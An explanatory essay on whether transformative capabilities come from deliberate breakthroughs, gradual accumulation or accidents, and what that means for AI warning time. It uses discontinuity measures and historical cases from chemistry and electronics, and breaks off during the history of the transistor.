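# Do transformative capabilities arrive through deliberate breakthroughs or unplanned accumulation?

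## What counts as a breakthrough, an accumulation or an accident?

A transformative capability is something a technology can do that changes an economy, a war or daily life on a large scale once people use it. People have reached such capabilities in three ways. In a deliberate breakthrough, they look for and find a new design or principle that lets them do what nobody could do before. In accumulation, many small improvements, or ever larger inputs of money, material and labour, add up to an equally large change. In an accident, people find something useful while looking for something else, or for nothing in particular.

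Researchers who study innovation have long argued over how much each route contributes, partly because the answer affects how governments should spend public money on research. If the best discoveries come by accident, a government may gain little by telling researchers what to look for. The question also matters for AI because developers keep producing systems with new abilities, some of them dangerous, and the way those abilities arrive affects how much warning everyone else gets.

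Officials need that notice because acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts call this the "evidence dilemma". Officials have a record to extrapolate from when a capability grows steadily, but may have very little when it jumps. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments may one day want to restrain AI development when they no longer can, possibly without having been able to tell when they passed the point of no return. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that because AI is hard to predict, states should decide who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before any danger threshold is crossed.

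### Two separate questions

Everyday language runs two things together. "Breakthrough" suggests a result that was both intended and sudden, and "accumulation" suggests one that crept up on everybody. But whether anyone aimed at a result is one question, and whether performance jumped ahead of its earlier trend is another. All four combinations occur, at least by reputation:

| | Performance jumped | Performance rose step by step |
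|---|---|---|
| **Someone aimed at the result** | Ammonia synthesis | Ever smaller transistors on computer chips |
| **Nobody aimed at the result** | Mauve, an early synthetic dye | Drug side effects that became uses |

These placements follow the popular version of each story, and checking the dates or the data can move a case to a different cell.

Discoveries vary in how far they were intended. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, studied the papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who had collected stories of lucky discoveries for decades. Yaqub sorted the cases by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and whether the discovery solved that problem or a different one. Charles Goodyear had spent ten years looking for a way to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. The contact with the stove was lucky, but it solved the problem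 he was working on, so the discovery is not an accident under the definition above. Viagra is an accident under that definition, because Pfizer was developing the drug for angina, a heart condition, when patients in the trials reported a different effect.

Other cases fall in between. Constantin Fahlberg found the sweetener saccharin during open-ended research into the properties of sugar. Yaqub points out that a sugar import company had set up the research programme, so the search was not entirely undirected.

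When a capability accumulates through many small improvements, each step may be deliberate even if no one intended the result. An engineer may set out to make a component five per cent better without the engineer or anyone else intending what a few hundred such improvements later make possible. Any judgement about whether the development was deliberate should therefore specify whether it refers to the individual step or the eventual capability, since the answers often differ.

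### Measuring a jump

Whether progress was sudden is easier to settle, because suddenness can be expressed as a number. The usual measure comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which AI Impacts, a small research group concerned with the future of AI, went through the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies. In this study, a discontinuity is progress well ahead of the earlier trend, and its size is how many years early the progress came.

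AI Impacts gives an example. Five years ago some metric (the quantity by which one judges progress, such as speed, cost or temperature) stood at 600 units. It had been rising by 2 units a year. Now a new development takes it to 800. The gain is 800 − 600 = 200 units, and at 2 units a year that is 100 years' worth of progress. Five years have actually gone by, so the development is 100 − 5 = 95 years early. In general:

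size of discontinuity = (new level − last level) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed

The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, catching up does not count as a discontinuity. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, the formula gives zero.

For metrics that grow by a constant percentage, one counts doublings instead of units. Suppose performance has been doubling every two years, and this year's best machine is eight times as good as last year's. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would normally take six years. It took one, so the machine is five years early, which is below the ten-year minimum. In a field that already moves quickly, even a startling product may count as a small discontinuity or none.

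The calculation is only as good as the trend line behind it, and drawing the line takes judgement. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was some 400 years early if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a steeper curve that also fits the earlier ships. For this reason, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, a researcher also judged each case by eye and reserved the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend. And the measure has nothing useful to say about first appearances. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on a trend that had never moved, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,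 usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.)

A jump in level also differs from a change of slope, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose the metric is again at 600 and rising by 2 a year. In one case, an invention lifts it to 800 overnight, and it then continues to rise by 2 a year. In the other, the yearly gain increases from 2 to 20 and stays there. After ten years the two are close, at 820 and 800, but after thirty years they are at 860 and 1,200.

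The change of slope matters more in the long run than the jump, though the jump makes a better news story. The two are easy to confuse. If someone records the second metric every year, the first fast year brings ten years of progress at the old rate, which puts it nine years ahead of the old trend and under the threshold. If they record it only every five years, the first new entry shows a gain of 100 units, or 50 years of progress at the old rate, and the same smooth acceleration counts as a 45-year discontinuity.

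Real trends can suddenly become steeper. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported that jumps and sharp changes of slope tend to occur together, but called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

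Speed is different from both discontinuity and change of slope. A metric that consistently doubles every four months has neither, but it still rises eightfold in a year. How long people have to prepare for its effects depends on that speed, however smooth the curve looks.

### Which metric, and which date?

The same invention can be a jump on one metric and unremarkable on another. AI Impacts lists several things that a new cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, might improve: the amount of cotton it can clean in a minute under perfect conditions, the amount a worker actually cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth, and the number of injuries. These need not all change together. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but the available evidence, which is weak, does not clearly show that they were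 a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Which metric matters depends on what one wants to know. For a general in 1945, a bomb that could destroy a city and be carried by a single aircraft was new, whatever it cost.

Some jumps occur when gradual progress crosses a threshold built into the metric. Aeroplanes gained speed and range bit by bit from 1903 onwards, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles in one hop. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace interprets this as years of gradual gains in aircraft speed reaching the Atlantic record all at once, when range passed the necessary minimum. Many things people care about have a similar threshold, because a machine that does nine tenths of a job often cannot replace whatever does all of it.

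The choice of date causes as much trouble as the choice of metric. One can date a technology from the idea, the first working example or wide use, and these may be decades apart. Physicists knew in the late 1870s that light falling on selenium produces a current. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Solar power entered the market for grid electricity 37 years later, according to *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018). It looks like a slow accumulation over more than a century if one dates it from the selenium experiments, and like a deliberate breakthrough if one looks only at 1954, when researchers who wanted a useful cell made one.

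The development lag is the time from the first working demonstration of a technology to its use on a scale that matters. Gross and colleagues measured something very close to this for 13 technologies, including the car, the mobile phone and nuclear power. They counted from the first laboratory test until the number in use reached a fifth of its peak, and found a median of 32 years and a range of 20 to 69. They admit that there is no right end point. They also chose only technologies that succeeded, so the median does not apply to a new invention that may still fail.

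In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo measured the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in each of 139 countries, and found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies. The two figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

The same confusion affects forecasts about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the date when AI can do something from the dates when firms deploy it and society changes as a result. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. If the respondents were consistent, the 69-year gap is largely a forecast of development lag, though answers to such surveys shift by ten years or more with the wording.

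Warning time runs from the first evidence outsiders could have acted on to the moment a capability has large effects. It can be longer than the development lag, because a theory or a trend may let outsiders predict the capability before anyone builds it. Grace argues that an observer in the 1950s could have foreseen the leap in the speed of intercontinental weapons, because rockets were improving faster than planes and a ballistic missile must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean.

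Warning time can also be much shorter than the lag, or close to zero, if the makers keep their demonstration secret. AI developers have commercial reasons to do that, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* adds that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one of the danger thresholds that developers publish.

### How developers train and test AI models

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. In initial training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each error to improve later predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the network further on worked examples and rewards it for good answers. The finished model can also use extra computation while answering,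 by writing out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scaling means improving models by using more training compute, more data and larger networks. Researchers have found fairly regular relations, called scaling laws, between these inputs and prediction error. The other main source of improvement is algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scaling up initial training produced most of the earlier gains, but since January 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and extra computation at the time of use.

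Developers choose a model's data, size and rewards, but they don't program its individual abilities by hand. They find out what the model can do by testing it, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. An ability that seems absent in smaller models and present in larger ones is called an emergent ability.

Benchmarks measure AI progress, but they have defects that speed and temperature do not. A score cannot go above 100 per cent, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. This leaves a short trend to extrapolate from and no room to show a later jump. Test questions also leak into training data and inflate the scores. Even without such leaks, a score may overstate how useful a model is in practical work.

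*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a simple test of whether AI is still on its old course, which is whether simple scaling models continue to predict performance or fail abruptly in many domains at once. But a scaling law can hold for the average prediction error while a particular skill that matters to a government or a hospital appears years earlier or later than anyone expected.

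## What do the case histories from chemistry show?

The histories of ammonia synthesis and mauve look more mixed than their reputations as a planned leap and a lucky one, once one checks what the chemists were seeking and how the figures changed afterwards. The same is true of two later cases: a pair of plastics that came from one company in the same year, and a family of ceramics that broke a temperature record by a wide margin.

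### Mauve

In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old student in London, was trying to make quinine, then the only effective remedy for malaria. His teacher, August Wilhelm von Hofmann, hoped to make quinine cheaply from coal tar, the sludge left over when gasworks made lighting gas from coal. According to Discover's *The Accidental Inventor*, Perkin started from one coal tar product and made a rust-coloured mud. He switched to a simpler one, aniline, and the mud came out nearly black. When he boiled it, he got crystals that turned water a brilliant purple, and he tried the purple on a piece of cloth.

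The colour withstood light and washing. Perkin gave up his academic career and opened a dye factory with his family's money. Andriani and Kaminska (2020) report in *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation* that he later denied the discovery had come from any "desire to produce a colouring matter". They also cite a historian's remark that chemists of the day stumbled on new colours almost every week and dismissed them as a nuisance. Perkin was unusual in testing the colour on cloth, perhaps because he painted and took photographs in his spare time, though that explanation is a guess.

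Several things had to exist before a purple sludge could be worth anything. Gas lighting had produced a large supply of unwanted coal tar, and Friedlieb Runge had already extracted aniline from it. England had a growing textile industry, and purple was fashionable but expensive. With buyers waiting, the new dyes spread quickly. Andriani and Kaminska count more than 2,000 new dyes from hundreds of companies within two decades. Smithsonian magazine's *Sometimes, a Scientific “Eureka!” Moment Really Does Change the World* gives about the same number, but over 50 years.

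Despite mauve's fame, it is hard to tell whether it was a jump. It was the first industrially made synthetic dye, so there was no earlier trend for it to depart from. The later growth in the number of dyes looks more like a change of slope. A series of prices for purple cloth might settle the question, but until someone produces one, mauve is counted as a jump because of its reputation.

### Old materials, new uses?

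Andriani and Kaminska see coal tar as an example of a general pattern they call exaptation. The word comes from biology, where it describes a trait that now serves a purpose it did not evolve for. In technology, it means using an existing thing for a purpose its makers did not have in mind. They argue that exaptation is a different route to invention from answering a need or applying a theory.

To test the idea, they traced eight radical innovations that came out of coal tar between 1856 and 1952. For each, they asked whether a need, a theory or an unexpected property of an existing material had led to the main result. They found that an unexpected property had contributed in all eight cases. In four (mauve, the first drugs against fever and pain, the first antipsychotic and the first antidepressant), they found that neither a need nor a theory had led to the result. They concluded that about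 half of the innovations were mainly exaptive.

That "half" should not be generalised far beyond the sample. Andriani and Kaminska chose coal tar because they had already noticed several lucky discoveries in its history, and apart from the dye itself they covered only medicine, leaving out explosives, photography and perfume. They acknowledge that the sample's size and scope limit their conclusions.

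Some of the sorting is also open to question. They list the fever drugs as meeting no need that anyone was pursuing. Yet by their own account, two researchers discovered by accident in 1874 that quinoline, a coal tar product, lowered fever, and other chemists then deliberately searched for a fever drug and made one in 1881.

A larger difficulty is that the coal tar stories make it easy to confuse exaptation with accident. Sulphanilamide is the clearest example of an old material put to a new use. Bayer patented it in 1908 as an ingredient for dyes, and the textile industry went on producing it for decades. In 1932 a Bayer team under Gerhard Domagk, which was testing whether dyes could kill bacteria, made a drug called Prontosil. Three years later scientists in Paris discovered that the body splits Prontosil in two, and that the active part was sulphanilamide. The material was old, but Domagk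 was looking for a cure for infections when his team made the drug.

The reverse happened with mauve. Nobody was looking for a dye, but Perkin made a new one from tar, which was already known.

The surgeon Joseph Lister's case is similar to Domagk's. In the usual account, Lister read Louis Pasteur's work on germs in 1865 and then looked for something to kill them. Andriani and Kaminska went through Lister's ward books in the Glasgow archives and found that he used carbolic acid, another coal tar product, on 8 December 1864. He had heard that the town of Carlisle put it in its sewage. If Andriani and Kaminska are right, Lister was using the acid before he read Pasteur's theory. But he had been working on wound infection for years, so, like Goodyear, he was not an accidental discoverer.

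The claim that coal tar shows how people find new uses for old materials therefore holds up reasonably well, but it doesn't follow that they were looking for something else. Bayer's chemists even reached Perkin's original goal this way, developing malaria drugs from methylene blue, a coal tar dye, in 1924 and 1930.

### Ammonia

Fritz Haber set out to make ammonia. Crops need nitrogen, but they can't absorb it in the form that makes up most of the air. At the start of the twentieth century, much of the nitrogen they could use came from sodium nitrate deposits in Chile. Explosives makers needed nitrogen compounds too, so a country cut off from Chile's supply would be short of both food and munitions.

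The reaction that would solve the problem looks simple. One volume of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two of ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃). Johnson (2022) points out in *Making Ammonia* that chemists knew of ammonia synthesis at the beginning of the nineteenth century, but industry took more than a hundred years to learn to do it on a large scale.

Ammonia was hard to make from nitrogen and hydrogen because it breaks up as it forms, and the mixture settles at an equilibrium where the two processes balance. The reaction gives off heat, so heating the mixture shifts the balance back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. Low temperatures favour ammonia, but the gases then react too slowly to be useful. According to Ekstrand's *Award ceremony speech* (1920), the address that accompanied Haber's Nobel Prize, Haber and Gabriel van Oordt tried about 1,000 °C at ordinary pressure in 1904, using iron to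 speed up the reaction, and got only traces of ammonia.

Pressure offers a way out, because four volumes of gas become two. At equilibrium the partial pressures of the three gases (the share of the total pressure that each contributes) obey

p(NH₃)² ÷ [p(N₂) × p(H₂)³] = K,

where K depends on temperature alone. Suppose one doubles the pressure without changing the mixture. The top of the fraction rises fourfold and the bottom sixteenfold, so the fraction falls to a quarter of K, and more ammonia must form to bring it back up. As long as ammonia makes up a small part of the gas, its share grows roughly in proportion to the pressure. Going from 1 to 200 atmospheres can thus raise it by a factor approaching 200.

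A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, doesn't change K, but it lets the gases reach equilibrium quickly at about 500 °C, where K is much more favorable than at 1,000 °C. Haber's best catalysts were the metals osmium and uranium. He and Robert Le Rossignol circulated the gas through a closed circuit at 150 to 200 atmospheres, and in July 1909 their apparatus worked.

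Haber had quarrelled with the physical chemist Walther Nernst, in print and at a scientific meeting, over where the equilibrium lay, and both sides had measured it again. In a preface to Johnson's book, the chemist Gerhard Ertl argues that Haber could not have succeeded without that controversy.

By then Haber had taken his idea to BASF, a German chemical company, which put Carl Bosch in charge of turning it into an industrial process. Bosch's Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), describes three problems that his staff worked on at the same time: getting cheap hydrogen and nitrogen, finding a catalyst that would last, and building a vessel that would hold the gas.

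Haber's catalysts were impractical because the world supply of osmium was only a few kilograms and oxygen or water soon ruined uranium. So the laboratory under Alwin Mittasch turned to screening, testing many candidates without first knowing why one should work. It kept 24 small test reactors running day and night for years and carried out 20,000 tests. Many of these tests served to improve catalysts the team already had, so the number of different substances was smaller. The best catalysts were mixtures based on iron, a metal that earlier chemists had tried on its own with poor results. BASF was applying for patents on such mixtures by January 1910. Bosch says that from the start the team had a broadly correct idea of why mixtures helped, but that a proper explanation took many more years.

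The vessel caused more trouble. Bosch's first two production tubes had steel walls about 30 mm thick, and both burst after 80 hours. He remarked that if he had filled them with osmium, the world's supply would have been lost. Bosch had trained as a metallurgist, and he examined the broken steel under a microscope, which chemical engineers almost never did at the time. Hydrogen had entered the steel and removed the carbon that gave it strength, leaving it brittle. Neither better insulation nor the other metals he first tried as protection helped.

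Bosch eventually stopped trying to keep hydrogen out of the reactor wall. The wall had to seal in the gas and withstand its pressure, and he used a separate part for each task. A thin lining of soft steel held the gas, and it could turn brittle without harm because a strong outer jacket held it in place. Small holes in the jacket let the hydrogen that seeped through the lining escape before it could do damage. The first reactor of this kind dates from March 1911. The jackets later buckled under external heating and there were several heavy explosions, so the engineers heated the reactors from inside.

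BASF's plant at Oppau began production in September 1913, four years after Haber's demonstration. If that counts as large-scale use, the development lag was very short. But BASF planned to make 30,000 tons of ammonia a year there, containing about 25,000 tons of nitrogen. That would have replaced around 5 per cent of the Chilean nitrate then consumed, which Ekstrand put at 500,000 tons of nitrogen or more. Later growth came from larger reactors, purer gas, better linings, and compressors that ran for six months at a stretch, up from half a day. The process now yields some 180 million tons of ammonia a year, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, or about 6,000 times what BASF planned for Oppau.

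Haber's process for capturing nitrogen from the air abruptly changed where people could make fertiliser, a change that a cost series does not show. Ekstrand compared the cost of making calcium nitrate, a fertiliser, by three nitrogen-capture methods. If the Norwegian method, which used electric arcs, cost 100, Haber's cost 103 and a third method 117, so Haber's was no improvement by that measure. But Ekstrand added that Haber's process made ammonia itself far more cheaply than its rivals did, and that any country could use it because it did not need cheap hydroelectric power.

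### Teflon and nylon

In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a 27-year-old chemist at DuPont, was working on a new refrigerant. DuPont sold one of its best refrigerants only to Frigidaire, and other refrigerator makers wanted something as good. Plunkett planned to make the new one from a gas called tetrafluoroethylene, so he prepared a hundred pounds of the gas for tests and stored it in metal cans on dry ice.

On the morning of 6 April he and his assistant, Jack Rebok, opened the valve of a can and nothing came out, although the scale showed that the can was still full. They removed the valve and shook the can upside down, and a little white powder fell out. The gas had polymerised, meaning its small molecules had joined into long chains, which chemists then believed this type of gas could not do. The powder was extremely slippery, and almost nothing reacted with it.

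Discover tells this story alongside that of nylon, which the same company announced that autumn. About ten years earlier, DuPont had hired Wallace Carothers to study how polymers form. In 1930 his colleague Julian Hill pulled a strand from a beaker of polyester and found that the cooled strand would stretch to four times its length and then hold firm. Stretching made the fibre strong, but this polyester melted in boiling water. The group turned to the related polyamides and made the first version of nylon in May 1934. Over the next nine months they surveyed more than 80 polyamides, narrowed them to five, and chose one that melted at 505 °F (263 °C), which they thought disappointingly low.

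Nylon is as good an example of a planned invention as any in chemistry, though the plan became clear only gradually. Discover first describes the research programme as aimed only at new scientific facts, then describes synthetic fibres as a major goal from the start. Each description may be true of different people in the company. The chemists knew what they wanted by 1930, and they found it by making and comparing dozens of candidates, much as Mittasch had.

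The discovery of Teflon owed something to planning. Plunkett knew little about polymers, but his colleagues knew more about them than almost anyone. He guessed at once what the powder was, then spent months working out which temperature and pressure had produced it. A chemist elsewhere, or ten years earlier, might well have thrown the can away.

Teflon had no ready use when it was discovered, and Plunkett thought it would cost too much for anyone to buy. The atomic bomb project became its buyer because it had to handle uranium hexafluoride, a gas that corroded other materials. Teflon reached consumers more than a decade after the war, once DuPont had brought down the cost. Nylon had a market from the start, in women's stockings, and took a little over four years to go from the first sample to the announcement. No one seems to have compiled a long record of slipperiness or chemical resistance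 against which to measure whether Teflon was a jump. The melting point of synthetic fibres rose from below 100 °C to 263 °C within a few years, but two data points are a weak basis for a trend.

### High-temperature superconductors

Superconductors are the only case here with a proper series of measurements. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts was about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911. It rose slowly to 23.3 kelvin by 1973, then stayed there for 13 years.

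Many physicists thought it would not go much higher. According to the standard theory, known as BCS after its authors' initials, vibrations in a crystal bind electrons into pairs, and the pairs flow without resistance. In its simplest form the theory makes the maximum temperature proportional to

ω × e^(−1/λ),

where ω is the frequency of the vibrations and λ the strength of their hold on the electrons. If λ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the second factor grows about sevenfold, so a tighter hold looks like the obvious way up. But attempts to push materials in that direction could backfire. When chemists altered the recipe of an oxide that superconducted at 13 kelvin, hoping to strengthen the effect, it changed its structure and became an insulator. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, people took the theory to imply a ceiling of around 30 kelvin.

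The theory was not quite so strict. Bednorz and Müller (1987), in *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, recall that Müller knew of calculations that hydrogen compressed into a metal would superconduct at around 100 kelvin. But nobody could make that material, and the theory did not single out the copper-containing ceramics that would break the record.

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, physicists at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, deliberately searched for better superconductors. Certain metal ions push the atoms around them out of place, and the two reasoned that an electron dragging such a distortion along would interact strongly with the crystal. They began in 1983 with nickel oxides, but every variation they tried over two years failed. By 1985 they were wondering whether the material they were looking for existed. Thomas (2014), in *Foresight, Unpredictability & Chance in Chemistry & Cognate Subjects*,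 recalls the biochemist John Kendrew saying that even experts can rarely see more than three years ahead in their own field, and Bednorz and Müller could not see even one year ahead.

Late that year Bednorz came across an article by three French chemists who were interested in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper as a catalyst. The oxide had the features the two physicists' theory called for. Bednorz made some within a day, but put off measuring it because the director of research was visiting. In January 1986 he cooled a sample and saw its resistance drop by half at 11 kelvin. After two weeks of adjustments, the drop began at 35 kelvin.

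Luck also played a part in this. Bednorz had meant to copy the French compound, but his method gave a mixture of two substances, and the superconductor was the one he had not meant to make.

The following year Ching-Wu Chu and colleagues found a related material, containing yttrium, that superconducts at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts puts the 1986 discovery 26 years ahead of the trend and the second 140 years ahead, and a rough calculation gives similar figures. Up to 1973 the record had risen by about 0.31 kelvin a year. At that rate the gain of 11.7 kelvin in 1986 would have taken 38 years, but it took 13, so it came 25 years early. Including the 1986 result raises the average to 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate the next 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years, but they took one.

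AI Impacts reports a faster pace from 1986 on, 5.7 kelvin a year, but its data run to 2015 and include hydrogen sulphide. That compound belongs to a class of materials that superconduct above 200 kelvin only at pressures of more than 150 gigapascals, or about 1.5 million atmospheres, according to *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching*. At ordinary pressure, the record reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there for more than 30 years, until a team in Houston raised it to 151 kelvin in 2026, as Cold Facts' *Scientists Break 30 Year Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure* (2026) reports. That gain of 18 kelvin in 33 years, about 0.5 a year, is close to the pace before 1986. For materials that can be used outside a high-pressure press, the faster progress that began in 1986 therefore lasted only seven years.

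The new ceramics could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is much cheaper than the liquid helium that older superconductors needed. But they did not transform the power grid, mainly because a higher operating temperature was not enough. Ceramics are brittle and hard to make into long wires, and the boundaries between their crystal grains obstruct the current. An engineer planning a cable needs to know how much current a kilometre of it can carry and what it costs, and neither figure improved sharply in 1987. The 2026 record is even further from practical use. The material holds its new state for at least three days at 77 kelvin, according to Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, but that state is not permanently stable.

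### What the cases share and where they differ

| | What the chemists sought | What had to exist first | From first sample to use | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mauve** | Quinine | Coal tar waste, aniline | Quick; some 2,000 dyes within two to five decades | First of its kind, so no earlier trend |
| **Ammonia** | Ammonia | Equilibrium theory, high-pressure equipment | 4 years to the first plant | Cost of nitrate level with the best rival |
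| **Teflon** | A refrigerant | Polymer research at DuPont | War use within years, consumer use in over a decade | No long series |
| **Nylon** | A synthetic fibre | The same polymer research | About 4 years to the announcement | Higher melting point, but too few data |
| **Ceramic superconductors** | A better superconductor | French work on catalysts | Wide use still lagging decades later | 26 and 140 years ahead of trend |

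In every case chemists made substances and observed how they behaved, and theory could narrow the search but not complete it. Haber could calculate what pressure and temperature to use, but not which metal would catalyse the reaction. Bednorz and Müller's idea led them towards copper, but the compound that superconducted was not the one they had set out to make. The deliberate searches involved a good deal of luck or trial and error, while the accidents happened to trained people in well-equipped laboratories. Such accidents may be more common in chemistry than in other fields because reactions so often yield unintended products.

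The deliberate searches differed in how sure anyone could be of success. Once Haber had measured the equilibrium, he and any competent reader of his papers knew that ammonia would form under pressure. The open questions were how fast the reaction would run, what steel the equipment needed and how much it would cost. Bednorz and Müller searched just as deliberately but without that assurance, and an outsider in 1985 would have had little reason to expect a result.

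Whether a discovery was planned also did not determine how long it took to matter. Mauve was an accident, but it sold quickly because dyers could use it with the cloth and customers they already had. The superconductors came from a planned search, but the lack of a cheap, flexible wire still limits their use.

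## What do the case histories from electronics show?

Inventors in electronics relied on the same mixture of search and luck as the chemists did. Electronics also has decades of yearly figures, which the chemical cases mostly lacked, so one can compare each invention's history with the trend it was part of.

### The vacuum tube

In the 1880s Thomas Edison noticed a stray current in his electric lamps. When he put a metal plate inside the bulb, current crossed the empty space between the plate and the hot filament, but only in one direction. According to the University of Houston, Edison saw no special value in this but patented it anyway, as he did with anything that might become valuable. The effect was first put to use in 1904.

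John Ambrose Fleming, an English scientist working for a British wireless telegraph company, was then looking for a better way to detect radio waves. The waves produce a current that rapidly changes direction, and a receiver has to turn it into one that flows only one way. Crystals could do this, but Fleming thought he could find something more efficient, and he also had to avoid a rival's patent. He remembered Edison's lamps, took one from a cabinet in his laboratory and found that it worked. National MagLab's *John Ambrose Fleming* points out that he could also explain why it worked, thanks to J. J. Thomson's research on the electron.

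Edison made his observation by accident, and Fleming found a use for it some twenty years later through a deliberate search. Fleming missed the next step, which Lee de Forest took within a few years by adding a third element, a grid of fine wire between the filament and the plate. A small voltage on the grid could control a much larger current, which made the tube an amplifier, something neither Edison nor Fleming had been looking for.

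### The transistor

Vacuum tubes were bulky and hot, and they burned out. In 1945 Mervin Kelly, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, started a programme of basic research on solids. William Shockley led its work on semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium whose ability to carry current depends on tiny amounts of impurity. Some impurities supply spare electrons, which makes the material n-type. Others leave holes, places where an electron is missing, which makes it p-type. A hole can move through the crystal and behaves like a positive charge.

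The group's official aim was to understand semiconductors from atomic theory upwards. But in his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, Bardeen (1956) recalled that people had long hoped to make a semiconductor amplifier. In April 1945 Shockley proposed making one using the field effect. He would put a voltage on a metal plate next to a thin film of semiconductor. The electric field would draw charges into the film or push them out, so a weak signal on the plate would control a stronger current through the film.

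Shockley's calculations indicated that the device should amplify, but every test failed. In some tests, the predicted effect was more than a thousand times the smallest the instruments could detect. John Bardeen joined the group that October, and by March 1946 he had an explanation. Part of the shortfall arose because electrons moved slowly through the poor-quality films. The rest, he proposed, came from "surface states", traps that hold electrons at the surface of the crystal. Trapped electrons cannot carry current, and they shield the interior from the field. By his calculation, the traps could block any measurable effect even if they were few compared with the atoms at the surface (Physics Today, 1997).

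The group then turned to studying surfaces. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) uses the laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what followed. On 17 November 1947 Walter Brattain, acting on a suggestion by the chemist Robert Gibney, found that he could overcome the traps by immersing the semiconductor in a conducting liquid. Four days later he and Bardeen had a working amplifier that used a drop of the liquid on silicon, but it responded only to very slow signals. On 8 December they switched to germanium, which a group at Purdue University had developed for wartime radar, and got a power gain of 330, though the voltage they needed had the opposite sign from the one they expected.

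To get rid of the slow liquid, Brattain evaporated gold onto the germanium. Something went wrong in the preparation, and the gold touched the germanium directly, although he believed a thin layer of oxide separated them. Bardeen described this more gently in his lecture, saying that none of the gold spots made the contact they wanted and that he and Brattain decided to see what would happen. On 15 December they found that a positive voltage on the gold increased the current at a nearby metal point, when the field effect should have reduced it. Bardeen concluded that holes were flowing from the gold into the germanium and across to the point.

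After that, the work was deliberate again. They estimated that the device would amplify power if the two contacts were about 0.005 cm apart. Brattain wrapped gold foil around the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil with a razor and pressed it onto the germanium. The device worked on the first day of testing, 16 December, and a week later the group played amplified speech to Bell's executives through headphones.

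By late November, Bardeen and Brattain were building amplifiers and measuring their gain, but they had not been looking for the principle by which the amplifier worked. Bardeen described it as "not anticipated at the start of the program". *A History of the Invention of the Transistor* (Brinkman, Haggan and Troutman, 1997) goes too far in calling the transistor "truly a discovery not an invention" because the two were studying surface states at the time. Much like Goodyear, they solved the problem they had set themselves by a route they had not planned.

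Researchers at Purdue were also close to inventing the transistor. Early in 1947 Ralph Bray, a student there, had noticed that germanium near a metal point resisted current much less than theory allowed, because he was injecting holes without knowing it. In January 1948, while Bell was still keeping the transistor secret, Bray's colleague Seymour Benzer suggested to Brattain that someone should put a second point contact close to the first. Brattain agreed that it might be a very good experiment and walked away. Bell announced the transistor on 30 June 1948, more than six months after it first worked.

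Shockley was annoyed at having missed the invention. He began designing a transistor on New Year's Eve in a Chicago hotel, and on 23 January 1948 he wrote down a version with a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers. A small voltage on the middle layer would control a large flow of electrons through it. The design needed no delicate point contacts, but it could work only if electrons could cross a layer full of holes without being lost, and nobody had shown that they could.

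The evidence came from John Shive, a colleague who knew nothing of Shockley's design. On 18 February Shive reported that he had made a transistor with its contacts on opposite faces of a thin wedge of germanium. The holes must have gone straight through the crystal, because the path around the surface was much longer. Shockley immediately presented his own idea.

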